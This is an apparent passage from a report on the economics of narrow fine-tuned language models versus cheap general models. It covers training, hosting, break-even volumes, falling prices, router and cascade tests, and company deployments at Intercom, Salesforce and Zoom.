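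A much smaller model can be almost free to train and still need a lot of work. In *When Smaller Models Win*, republished by O'Reilly, Rosenblat (2026) describes a chess model with 15 million parameters that he trained from scratch on a Mac mini at home. He already owned the computer, so the remaining expense was design work. The model correctly predicted a human player's next move 27 per cent of the time, and he expects to do a lot better with a larger model and a tokenizer that splits each move into parts. Rosenblat gives neither the training time nor the cost, and he did not run a general model on the same test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the narrow model was better value.

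For most developers he recommends LoRA instead, though he doesn't report an adapter of his own. His chess example also suggests a third option, conventional software. Stockfish, a conventional chess program, plays better than any human and runs on ordinary computers. Some steps of an application function, such as checking that a formula's brackets match, need only a few lines of code and no language model.

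### Hosting, upkeep and retraining

Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies, charged $8.00 an hour for a dedicated H100 in November 2026, or $5,760 for a 30-day month. The price had been $7.00 in July, according to Morph's *Fireworks AI Pricing* (2026). Renting a bare H100 at Spheron's rate would cost about $1,450 a month, but the company renting it would have to install and maintain the serving software itself. Fireworks AI shuts down an idle deployment after an hour by default, which saves money when work arrives in bursts. If meetings arrive steadily, the chip would keep running all day.

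Sharing a machine lowers the cost. According to Fireworks AI's *Cost structure*, one deployment can hold up to 100 adapters, so a company with ten narrow functions on the same base model would pay $576 a month for each. The newer price page also lists fine-tuned models on shared servers, where customers pay by the token.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is a rough guide to token prices. It has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and Fireworks AI sells it at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. If running such a model with an adapter cost the same as running it alone, processing the standard meeting would cost 0.06 cents.

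Someone also has to maintain the model. An allowance of $1,500 a month would pay for about three days of an engineer's time to sample the output, investigate complaints and update the software. Changes to the product cost extra. If customers want the minutes to include a list of risks, a narrow model may need new examples, another training run and another round of checks, whereas with a general model the owner can add a sentence to the prompt.

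Base models also change, and an adapter works only with the model it was trained on. Thinking Machines withdrew the Llama 3.1 models and much of the Qwen3 family from its service in June 2026. A company can keep using an open model elsewhere, because anyone may host the weights, but it misses the improvements in newer models. Spreading the building cost over 12 months is therefore reasonable, though the narrow model's useful life may be shorter.

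Closed base models leave the owner with less choice. Under OpenAI's retirement schedule, each fine-tuned model shuts down with its base. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini will shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI gave notice on October 14, three months ahead, although on the same page it promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after January 6, so customers will not be able to train a successor there. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, a small general model, as the replacement.

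The remaining fine-tuned models are also expensive to run. OpenAI lists a fine-tuned o4-mini at $4 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens. Processing the standard meeting would cost 4.8 cents, 38 times as much as with GPT-6 Luna, before counting the tokens o4-mini uses for reasoning.

### What the general model costs

The buyer of a general model pays almost only for tokens. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's November prices, and *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) compares cheaper models from several suppliers.

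| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Standard meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | 10 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | 2.5 cents |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from January 1, 2027 | $1.50 | $7.50 | 1.9 cents |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until December 31, 2026 | $0.75 | $3.75 | 0.9 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.125 cents |
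| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | $0.05 | $0.20 | 0.06 cents |

OpenAI also has a half-price tier, which would bring GPT-6 Luna down to about 0.06 cents.

Long prompts used to be a strong reason to fine-tune, but discounts for repeated text have weakened it. Suppose a help desk sorts a million complaints a month, and each request has 1,500 tokens of instructions and a 200-token complaint, and gets a 5-token answer. Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $13,800 a month at full price. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for input it rereads from a cache, which would cut the bill to about $2,100. Caching would cut the monthly bill for GPT-6 Luna from $173 to $38. A narrow model that needs no instructions would cost $11 a month at the Nemotron price, $27 less than Luna with caching.

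Reasoning can add more to the cost than the prompt does. According to OpenAI's rate card for large companies, a higher reasoning setting leaves the price per token unchanged but can increase the number of tokens. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the standard meeting would cost 18 cents instead of 10 with a flagship model. Under the same rate card, OpenAI bills ChatGPT's features in Excel and Word at ordinary token rates. The default model there is GPT-5.6 Sol, whose input price is 20 times that of GPT-5.6 Luna, which is also available. A customer could make most of the possible saving by switching to Luna, if it does the work well enough.

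Depending on a supplier's model brings risks and extra work beyond the listed price. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double at New Year. According to Anthropic's page for its Fable models, customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for a period. Anthropic also keeps data from these models for 30 days by default, which a client's confidentiality rules may forbid. When a supplier retires a model, the software maker has to test the replacement.

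Competition among the cheapest models limits the risk. In Franzen's comparison, the four cheapest came from Meta, Xiaomi, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and the standard meeting would cost 0.11 to 0.18 cents with any of them. A company that keeps a good set of test cases can switch between them. The owner of a narrow model also depends on suppliers, as the rise in Fireworks AI's chip prices shows.

### Who pays for training

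Laboratories train general models whether or not a given company uses one to summarise its meetings. They recover the cost from all their customers, including programmers and scientists whose work no narrow model could do. One training run can serve any number of requests, but each request needs its own inference, a difference Epoch AI also stresses.

If *G* is the cost of training a general model and *F* the cost of training each of *n* narrow ones, then

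total training cost = *G* + *n* × *F*

Narrow models reduce the total cost only if they make some general model unnecessary, and most depend on one instead. The $25,800 budget is so low because others have already spent far more on training general models. Alibaba paid to train Qwen, and a company that fine-tunes Qwen gets the benefit free. A company that distils from Claude Fable 5.2 pays $1,000 for 10,000 summaries and contributes to that model's training only through whatever share of the training cost is included in the price.

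The addition is small when developers fine-tune an existing model. Liquid AI trained LFM2-2.6B on 10 trillion tokens. Developers could make about 95,000 narrow versions, each with one pass over 105 million tokens of meetings, before they had processed that many tokens again. Training from scratch adds much more. If a thousand companies each trained a model on Mellum's scale, they would spend at least $170 million on chips, much of it to teach every model the same basic knowledge.

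One way narrow models could save training costs is for a company to build a few of them instead of its own general model. If Bloomberg had needed only to sort headlines and find names, for example, it could have trained small models for those two tasks and avoided most of the cost of BloombergGPT.

Laboratories could also train fewer general models because they have lost customers. Moving application functions to narrow models seems unlikely to have that effect. A million meeting summaries bring in $1,250 at GPT-6 Luna's price, and laboratories build flagships mainly for harder work. They would also still need large models as teachers for narrow ones.

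Companies can share the costs of a narrow model in the same way if many of them use the same one. JetBrains spreads the cost of Mellum over all the users of its editors. Rosenblat mentions Docling, a family of open models starting at 258 million parameters that extract text from PDF files. A company that downloads Docling, or Liquid AI's meeting model, pays for testing and hosting but not for training.

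### The break-even volume

A narrow model pays for itself when the savings on each request add up to its fixed costs:

requests per month = monthly fixed cost of the narrow model ÷ (general price per request − narrow running cost per request)

If the narrow model's running cost is the higher of the two, no volume is enough.

For the standard meeting, the building cost spread over a year is $2,150 a month. Upkeep brings the fixed cost to $3,650 a month. A dedicated chip adds its rent, but the running cost is then almost zero until the chip is full. The last three columns show how many meetings per month the narrow model needs to break even.

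| Narrow model's hosting | Fixed cost per month | Against a flagship (10 cents) | Against GPT-6.2 Sol (2.5 cents) | Against a small general model (0.125 cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared server, 0.06 cents a meeting | $3,650 | 37,000 | 150,000 | 5.6 million |
| Bare H100 at $2.01 an hour | $5,100 | 51,000 | 204,000 | 4.1 million |
| Fireworks AI's H100 at $8.00 an hour | $9,410 | 94,000 | 376,000 | 7.5 million |

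The choice of rival changes the answer by a factor of about 80 to 150, far more than the choice of hosting does.

One chip could not handle the 7.5 million meetings a month. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues' energy formula gives 365 joules of chip energy per meeting for a model with 8 billion parameters, equivalent to about half a second of an H100's time at full power. A chip running nonstop at full power could therefore handle about 5 million meetings a month. At $8.00 an hour, each meeting would cost 0.116 cents, slightly less than GPT-6 Luna's price. The chip would have to be busy 93 per cent of the time to match that price, before any spending on staff or training. A single company would be unlikely to reach that level because its meetings fall in working hours. The cheaper chip would have to be busy about 82 per cent of the time to reach its break-even point.

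A company with 500 meetings a day, or about 15,000 a month, would pay $1,500 a month with a flagship model and $19 with a small general model. A narrow model with these fixed costs would cost more than either. Switching from the flagship to the small general model would save almost $1,500 a month and require only new prompts and a round of testing.

Different assumptions move the break-even point a long way. These cases all use the shared server.

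| Change | Against a flagship | Against a small general model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37,000 | 5.6 million |
| No staff costs at all | 2,800 | 420,000 |
| The general model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning | 20,000 | 2.2 million |
| The narrow model passes 10 per cent of meetings to a flagship | 41,000 | Never |

Without staff costs, the fixed cost is only $275 a month. Coding agents could bring a project closer to that figure, but somebody still has to judge whether the summaries are right. In the last case, calls to the flagship add a cent to the average cost per meeting, which is eight times what the small general model costs for the whole job.

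Under this formula, a narrow model is more likely to save money when a company has a very large bill and no cheaper general model is good enough. Even the $9,410 in the table is less than 4 per cent of Intercom's old bill of $250,000 a month. Workbooks would have the lowest break-even point. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $15.93 per task in Vals AI's test of financial modelling, so a narrow model with a fixed cost of $3,650 a month would break even at about 230 tasks a month, ignoring its running cost. Against GPT-6 Luna, which cost 14 cents a task, it would break even at about 26,000. However, no existing narrow model has been shown to do this work.

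If the model runs on users' own laptops, the software maker has no hosting bill, and each user pays about 0.02 cents for the electricity to summarise a meeting. A product that summarises 10 million meetings a month would avoid a monthly bill of $12,500 for GPT-6 Luna. This is the best financial case for a narrow meeting-summary model over a cheap general one, though a small general model could run on the same laptops without fine-tuning.

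### Falling prices

Any investment in a narrow model is also a bet that general models will stay expensive, but their prices have been falling quickly. Across six benchmarks over three years, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. The fastest drops were the most recent, so it is less certain that they will continue.

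Later work found slower but still rapid declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of about 5 to 10 times per year for a given benchmark score. It also cites estimates of the cost per correct answer, which account for failed attempts and the number of tokens a model generates. By these estimates, the cost fell 24.5-fold per year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another. *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced models.

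Du's rates are lower partly because they follow the price of a class of models that also improves over time. The quality-adjusted rates are more relevant to someone who needs meeting summaries of a fixed quality. But those rates are based on exam-style questions, and nobody has measured how fast the price of an acceptable summary falls.

List prices do not fall steadily either. On Anthropic's price list from autumn 2025, the standard meeting would cost 0.3 cents with Claude Haiku 3, 1 cent with Haiku 3.5 and 1.25 cents with Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic's small models became more expensive as they improved. Haiku 5.5 then came out at a tenth of Haiku 4.5's price. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the meeting would cost 3 cents at the prices listed in March 2026 by UsagePricing, a price tracker. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI now recommends in its place, costs one twenty-fourth as much.

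At autumn 2025 prices, a narrow model on the shared server would have broken even with Haiku 4.5 at 307,000 meetings a month. With its own costs unchanged, it needs 5.6 million a month to break even with Haiku 5.5, about 18 times as many.

French-Owen makes the opposing case to Rosenblat's in an article published the same day, August 26, 2026. His news page cost 10 cents, and using GPT-5.6 Luna to search thousands of emails cost tens of cents. Both tasks are open-ended, and a developer could not easily collect training examples for them, so cheap general models have lowered costs where narrow ones are hardly an option. Four weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna with a 50 per cent lower input price and a 58 per cent lower output price. The same news page would then cost 4 to 5 cents if the new model used as many tokens, and French-Owen would only have to change the model's name in his software.

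His evidence is informal, since he judged the pages "pretty decent" without measuring their quality. He also expects businesses to need much more work on permissions and on protection against malicious instructions hidden in documents. But OpenAI is aiming its cheaper models at the same market as narrow models, and suggests them for uses such as analyzing documents at large scale and classifying customer messages.

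The effect on an investment can be calculated. Suppose the price of sufficient quality falls steadily by a factor of *g* each year. If the narrow model cost nothing to run, its total saving, however long it stayed in use, could never exceed

annual bill at today's prices ÷ ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a fivefold fall each year, the limit is 0.62 of a year's bill, or about seven and a half months of savings at today's prices. With a tenfold fall, it is about five months.

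Upkeep tightens the limit. For a company with 50,000 meetings a month that currently needs either a flagship or a narrow model to meet its standard, the flagship costs $5,000 a month. The narrow model costs $25,800 to build, then $1,530 a month to maintain and run on a shared server.

| Price of a good enough general model | Narrow model stops saving after | Total saved by then | Result after the building cost |
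|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | – | $3,470 each month | Pays back in 7.4 months |
| Halves every 1.10 years | 23 months | $31,600 | Gain of $5,800 |
| Falls fivefold each year | 9 months | $12,400 | Loss of $13,400 |
| Falls tenfold each year | 6 months | $8,600 | Loss of $17,200 |

A project that seems to pay for itself in under eight months could therefore lose half the money spent on it. The calculation assumes the company would test and adopt each cheaper model promptly and the narrow model's costs would stay the same. Companies often take longer to switch, which would make the narrow model's savings last longer. Prices can also rise. If small general models returned to Haiku 4.5's price, the break-even point would drop back to 307,000 meetings a month.

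Rosenblat reports that Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla advises companies to use the largest general model while they work out what they need, and to consider a smaller one once the problem is clear. Because prices are falling, a cheap general model may be good enough by then. A company can check by running its logged requests through the cheapest general models before training a narrow model. If they all fail, the same logs will serve as training data.

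## Tests of systems that combine small and large models

If a cheap model fails on only some of a company's logged requests, the company can use a larger model for those and keep the cheap one for the rest. A router chooses which model to use before either one answers. A cascade lets the small model answer first and calls the large one only if a check rejects the result. The small model can be narrow or general, but most published tests use general models, so they provide only indirect evidence about narrow ones.

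### How routers and cascades work

Cruciani and Verdecchia, in *Choosing to Be Green*, describe a simple way to build each. To make a router, a developer would:

1. run every available model on examples with known answers;
2. label each example with the model that got it right for the least energy, or with the smallest model if they all failed;
3. train a small classifier to predict that label from the request alone.

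In use, the classifier picks a model and only that model runs. A cascade works differently:

1. The small model answers, and the software gives the answer a confidence score. If the answer is a category, the score can be the probability the model assigned to it.
2. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software returns the answer.
3. Otherwise, the software sends the original request to the next larger model. The largest model's answer is always final.

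A router predicts how hard each request is and runs only the model it selects. A cascade checks the first model's answer before deciding whether to run a second, so each request it passes on incurs the cost and waiting time of both models.

The best-known early systems are FrugalGPT, a 2023 cascade, and RouteLLM, a 2024 router trained on people's preferences between models' answers. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RouteLLM cut costs by up to 85 per cent while matching GPT-4's performance.

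### When a cascade stops paying

The expected cost of a cascade with two models is

cost per request = small-model cost + share passed on × large-model cost

Suppose Claude Haiku 5.5 summarises the standard meeting for 0.125 cents, and the software passes one summary in five to Claude Fable 5.2, at 10 cents each. The average cost is 0.125 + 0.2 × 10, or about 2.1 cents, which is 79 per cent less than using Fable for everything. The cascade stops saving money when the share passed on reaches 1 − (small-model cost ÷ large-model cost). The same formula works for energy.

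| Small model, then large model | Small | Large | Average with 20% passed on | Saves nothing once the share passed on reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.125 cents | 10 cents | 2.1 cents | 99% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.5 cents | 10 cents | 4.5 cents | 75% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, GPT-6 Luna | 0.06 cents | 0.125 cents | 0.085 cents | 52% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, large general model (energy) | 0.17 Wh | 2.4 Wh | 0.65 Wh | 93% |

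The formula leaves out the cost of checking Haiku's summaries. If Fable had to compare each summary with its transcript, reading the two would cost 8.4 cents each time, and most of the saving would be gone even if the software never passed a meeting on to Fable.

It also ignores mistakes. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give a matching formula for the error rate:

error rate = (1 − *p*) × *e*ₛ + *p* × *e*ₗ + cov(passed on, large model wrong) − cov(passed on, small model wrong)

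Here *p* is the share of requests passed on to the large model, and *e*ₛ and *e*ₗ are the error rates of the small and large models. The first two terms give the error rate when requests are passed on at random. Each covariance measures how closely the requests passed on match the ones that model gets wrong. Suppose the small model would get 200 of 1,000 summaries wrong and the large one 50. Passing on 200 at random would leave about 170 wrong summaries, while passing on exactly the 200 that the small model gets wrong would leave at most 50 for the same money.

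Zellinger and Thomson tested three cascades on hard mathematics problems, with Qwen3-235B as the large model. The first model in each cascade estimated whether its own answer was right. If waiting time cost nothing, sending every problem straight to Qwen was generally better than using a cascade once a mistake cost more than $0.10. The cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B was the exception, and remained competitive even when a mistake cost thousands of dollars. That model was less accurate than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B but better at detecting its own errors. It also graded the answers, which may have biased the results slightly in its favour.

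The cascade of Haiku and Fable saves 7.9 cents per meeting summary compared with Fable alone. If a bad summary wastes five minutes of someone's time, worth $5 at $60 an hour, the saving disappears once the cascade produces 1.6 more bad summaries per hundred than Fable would.

### Savings in tests

The claim that dynamic model selection can save up to about 25 per cent of energy comes from a proof of concept by Cruciani and Verdecchia. They used a decision tree as the small model and a neural network as the large one to recognise handwritten digits in tiny images, and tested no language models.

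| System | Share of images left to the tree | Accuracy | Energy for the whole test (millionths of a Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 100% | 73% | 0.13 |
| Neural network | 0% | 98% | 40.80 |
| Cascade | 65% | 92% | 32.12 |
| Router | 62% | 88% | 30.83 |

The cascade saved 21 per cent of the energy and the router 24 per cent, but the cascade made four times as many errors as the neural network and the router six times as many. The saving was also far smaller than the cost formula predicts. With 35 per cent of images passed on, the cascade should have used about 14 millionths of a watt-hour. The network probably uses much of its energy on each run however many images it processes. A company that keeps a large model running for a few difficult requests would have the same problem.

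Language-model routers have had mixed results. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on ten sets of questions, with 13 flagship models to choose from. At best, a router matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the most accurate single model, at 31.7 per cent lower cost. FrugalGPT struggled to save money without losing accuracy. A commercial router from OpenRouter, which chose from its own list of models, was 24.7 per cent less accurate than GPT-5.

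In a simpler test, *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial routers in 14 settings with a program that chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The program used the two models in proportions that made its average cost equal to the router's. The routers were 1 to 10.5 percentage points less accurate than the program, although the smallest gap was within the margin of error.

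Most of the routers responded much more to the kind of question than to its difficulty. That is of little use within a single application function, such as repairing a formula or summarising a meeting, because the kind of request is already known. A router there has to separate easy requests from hard ones of the same kind. Within each source of questions, Wang and colleagues found correlations between difficulty and the strength of the chosen model ranging from −0.12 to +0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Belcak and colleagues' estimates of replaceable calls also depend on sorting calls by kind.

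Sending the very hardest requests to the large model isn't worthwhile either, because it often fails on those too. In the same study, accuracy was 6.3 points higher when the second-hardest fifth of questions went to the large model than when the hardest fifth did. Wang and colleagues also built a router that did sort questions by difficulty, but it did no better than random choice. They conclude that a router can add little when the two models are well chosen.

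Cascades look better in *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026), which tested eight models on five sets of questions. Two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing three or more models added at most 0.43 points. But splitting requests at random between two models would also beat the best single model within budget whenever the budget fell between their prices. Some of the gain therefore comes from mixing models, and it is unclear how much comes from identifying difficult requests.

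Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues (2026) trained a router on measured energy instead of prices in *Measured Joules, Learned Routes*. They ran nine open models on every question and recorded the energy each answer took. On one arithmetic problem, a half-billion-parameter Qwen model got the right answer with 82 joules. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used 2,864 joules to reach the same answer, and a Llama model of the same size used 638 joules and got it wrong. During training, the router received a reward only when the chosen model was right, and a larger one if that model used less energy than the others. It reached about the same accuracy as an existing router, roughly 60 per cent, with 23 per cent less energy per answer (0.47 Wh against 0.61). These figures cover only the graphics chips that produced the answers and leave out the energy used by the router.

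A narrow model can also choose which models handle a task. NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* describes an 8-billion-parameter model, adapted from Qwen3-8B, that directs larger models and software tools. NVIDIA reports that the combination did better than GPT-5 on three tests at lower cost. The saving comes from calling the large models less often, not from replacing them.

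### A banking benchmark

In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (2026), Rahul Nambiar tried to improve a cheaper model's instructions before calling a larger one. He argues that the same prompt can leave different models open to different failures, so he adapted the instructions to each model on a banking benchmark. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. He compared success on tasks held back from development, and the full cost of inference, at three budget settings.

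Nambiar's title gives a cost of 7 per cent of the frontier model's. By the cascade formula, a system at that cost could pass at most 7 per cent of its work to a model as expensive as the frontier one, even if the cheap model were free. Most of the result must therefore come from a cheap model with instructions written for it. Since Nambiar's method changes prompts and needs no fine-tuning, this supports the view that a small general model can compete with a narrow one.

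His costs exclude developer time. At the $15,000 a month assumed earlier, one month of an engineer's work would cost as much as the method saves on a frontier-model bill of about $16,000. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark has known outcomes, but a bank might learn of a failure only when a customer complains.

### What a personal machine can answer

*Intelligence per Watt* examines how many requests a local model, running on the user's own computer, could handle. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters, on about a million single questions. Half were real messages to ChatGPT, and most of the others were reasoning problems. For the chat messages, they counted a local model as successful if GPT-4o judged its answer at least as good as the one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model.

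For 88.7 per cent of the questions, at least one local model succeeded. Reaching that figure requires choosing the best model for each question after seeing all the answers. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on 71.3 per cent, but it needs far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. Qwen3-14B succeeded on about 60 per cent. Choosing afterwards also lets lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions raise the score. On one graduate-level test, the score was 83.6 per cent when choosing afterwards, compared with 51.5 per cent for the best single model.

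Everyday requests were easier, and gpt-oss-120b succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time on chat messages about office and administrative work. All the models were general-purpose.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80.2 million requests, divided between four small models on Apple computers and Qwen3-235B in a data centre.

| Router | Energy saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80.4% | 73.8% |
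| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 44.5% |

The imperfect routers save almost exactly 80 and 60 per cent of what the perfect one saves, because the simulation assumes that every misrouted request goes to the large model. That assumption also keeps the quality of the answers unchanged. A real router also sends some hard requests to small models. In the simulation, 19.3 per cent of requests were too hard for the local models. If a router misjudged a fifth of those, about 4 per cent of all requests would get a poor answer from a small model without the error being detected.

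Overall accuracy can hide this. Because local models could handle 80.7 per cent of the simulated requests, a router that sent everything to them would be right 80.7 per cent of the time. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports that its trained routers chose the smallest model almost every time. They were right for 79.3 per cent of one test set because the smallest model was the correct choice for that share of it. On medical exam questions, the router's choices led to correct answers 39 per cent of the time, compared with about 83 per cent for a perfect choice of model.

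Saad-Falcon and colleagues' simulation also assumes that the large model handles 16 requests at a time. If it handled more at once, the energy saving would be smaller.

### Recognising a failed answer

All these systems need some sign that the small model has failed or is about to. If they misjudge this, they either waste money on an unnecessary call to the large model or let a failure reach the user. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026), a router based on gpt-oss-120b called for too little help in 18 per cent of cases and too much in 33 per cent. It solved 74 per cent of the problems, compared with 56 per cent for the cheapest method, but used almost four times as many tokens. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, criticises most methods because they merge both kinds of mistake into a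 single score. It also warns that a router goes out of date when a supplier changes one of the models, which adds to the upkeep.

A cascade usually relies on the small model's own confidence to decide whether to accept its answer or try a larger model, but a model can be confidently wrong. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. The software uses past examples to work out which answers are plausible, and accepts the small model's answer only if there is just one. This suits complaint sorting, where the possible answers are a fixed list. Bouchard's simulations show that even with a good confidence score, extra models add little if the score mainly reflects difficulty that all the models share, because the cascade then pays for larger models that also fail.

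Some functions allow a check that is more reliable and takes less computation. After a small model repairs a formula, a spreadsheet program can run the new formula with almost no computation and pass the request to a large model if the formula returns an error. If the small model gets 20 of 100 repairs wrong and 15 of those return an error, the large model receives only 15 requests, but the other 5 wrong formulas reach users. The program can catch some of these by testing the formula on rows where the user has already entered the right result.

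Software can check a meeting summary's format and whether each action item names someone who attended. It can also require the model to cite a line of the transcript for each decision and confirm that the line exists. These checks can't detect a decision that the summary leaves out. To find one, a person or another model has to reread the whole transcript, which is most of the work of summarizing it.

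*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) describes a partial substitute for Fable's check. Several small models each write a full answer, and the software calls the large model if the answers differ in meaning. Three summaries from models priced like Haiku 5.5 would cost under 0.4 cents, compared with 8.4 cents for Fable's check. But if all three summaries omit the same quiet remark, the software will find no difference and send out a summary without it.

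Adding a second checker does not always improve detection. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), passing the least certain 20 to 30 per cent of cases to a second checker gave the best results for three types of error. For a fourth type, passing on any cases made detection worse.

A cascade may also have few errors to correct. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, ran routing tests that included summaries of long texts. Across all the tests, a 30-billion-parameter model came within 8 points of a frontier model. Because the gap is so small and checking is so expensive, a software maker could reasonably use one model to summarize every meeting and have Fable check one summary in 50, at an average cost of 0.17 cents per meeting. The software maker could then estimate how common bad summaries are, though this would not fix the individual ones.

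## What companies have deployed

Some companies have switched from general models to narrow ones for some functions in deployed products, and others have switched back. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Intercom, a customer-service company, has published the most useful account because it tested its replacements on live traffic.

### Customer service at Intercom

Intercom now calls itself Fin, after its AI agent for answering customers, according to Compare the Cloud's *Fin Voice 2 ships with a purpose-built model*. Before the agent can look up an answer, it has to identify the customer's problem. GPT-4.1 used to do this with more than 5,000 tokens of instructions and over 80 examples. Much of that text dealt with messages that contain no problem, such as "thanks" or "one moment".

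Engineers at Fin split the job between two narrow models. ModernBERT, a small model that assigns labels, detects whether there is a problem. If there is, Qwen3-14B with a LoRA adapter states it. The engineers trained the first model on a million examples and the second on 60,000, after removing names and other personal details. They then measured how often the agent could answer with each candidate model doing the second job.

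| Model describing the problem | Conversations answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, not fine-tuned | 18.0% |

These results separate the effect of model size from the effect of specialisation better than most academic tests do. Fine-tuning more than tripled the larger Qwen model's answer rate, and the extra 6 billion parameters added 8 points. A version trained on a narrower selection of conversations reached only 36.4 per cent, because it had learned to write nothing unless the problem was very clear. The untuned model's 18 per cent may be too low, since Fin does not say what instructions that model received.

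In live tests, the first narrow model cut the cost per conversation by 5 per cent but also lowered the answer rate by 0.5 percentage points. The second cut the cost by a further 12.5 per cent and lowered the answer rate by another 0.1 points. Customer satisfaction did not change. At two million conversations a week, the combined 0.6-point drop means 12,000 fewer answers a week. Fin charges $0.99 for each conversation it resolves, so it could lose up to about $50,000 a month in fees. The task is probably the summarisation that had cost Intercom $250,000 a month, and if so, the change still seems worthwhile. But GPT-4.1 was the only closed general model in the comparison, and a cheaper one might have saved as much without any training.

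According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026), the company then replaced the model that writes the answers, switching from Claude Sonnet 4.0 to its own Apex 1.0 in March for nearly all English chat and email. VentureBeat reports that Apex resolved 73.1 per cent of customers' problems, compared with 71.1 per cent for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and cost about a fifth as much as a frontier model.

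Although Apex is narrow, Intercom told VentureBeat that it has hundreds of billions of parameters. Intercom declined to name the open model it started from. Some of the saving may come from no longer paying an AI laboratory's profit margin. Intercom expanded its AI team from about 6 researchers to 60 over three years. At the $15,000 a month assumed earlier for an engineer, a team of 60 would cost $900,000 a month, which few software makers could justify for one product.

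By November 2026, Fin listed nine models for different stages of the work, including a successor to Apex. It reports that a version for multi-step procedures confirmed 15 per cent more resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic has since replaced with Sonnet 5.5. In March, Intercom still described itself as a very heavy customer of Anthropic, for other parts of its agent and for its own programming.

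### Small models around a large one

Agentforce, a product from the customer-management software company Salesforce, once ran entirely on one rented model. Eighteen months later, according to Salesforce's *How We Cut Inference Spend by Right-Sizing Our Models*, narrow models choose the topic, look for malicious instructions, rank search results and check the answers. A frontier model still does the hardest part, the multi-step reasoning.

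A fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, chooses the topic from up to 200 labels. Salesforce says this takes about 26 milliseconds, compared with 1,446 for a general model, although a table in the same article gives roughly 50 milliseconds and one second. Accuracy on safety topics rose from 95 to 99 per cent. Despite its title, the article gives no spending figures. It also gives no results for gpt-oss-20b before fine-tuning, so the speed gain could come mostly from using a smaller model.

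Zoom uses a similar mix for its meeting features. In November 2023 it claimed nearly GPT-4's quality at 6 per cent of the inference cost. Zoom later reported that, in its own blind tests, the system made over 20 per cent fewer errors than GPT-4 in meeting recaps and 60 per cent fewer in lists of next steps. The system combined several models, some of them large and commercial, so these results do not show how well the small ones would perform alone.

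Zoom has since trained a small model with 2 billion parameters, which it intends to customise for specialised work. It has also added a 49-billion-parameter model, according to The Letter Two's *Zoom Turns to Nvidia's Nemotron to Power Its AI Companion* (October 2025). Cloud Communications' *Zoom pioneers the next era of custom enterprise AI with NVIDIA* describes a router that sends specific tasks to small models and complex reasoning to a fine-tuned large one. Zoom's technology chief told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the system starts with small models and moves to larger ones when necessary.

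Even a narrow model can be too large for its job. *How Small Can You Go?* (Huang, Drietomský and colleagues, 2026) describes a working payments system that extracts merchants' details from abbreviated bank records. The system uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a LoRA adapter and has an F1 score of 0.97. Its developers still found its memory use, delay and cost too high, so they tested 24 model variants, the smallest with 270 million parameters.

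### Functions on the user's own device

Microsoft built Mu, one of the smallest models in this group, to change settings in Windows. Mu has 330 million parameters and runs on the AI chip in some Windows laptops (Microsoft, *Introducing Mu language model*, 2025). A user types a request in ordinary words, and Mu converts it into a command that changes the setting. Microsoft offered the function to testers in June 2025.

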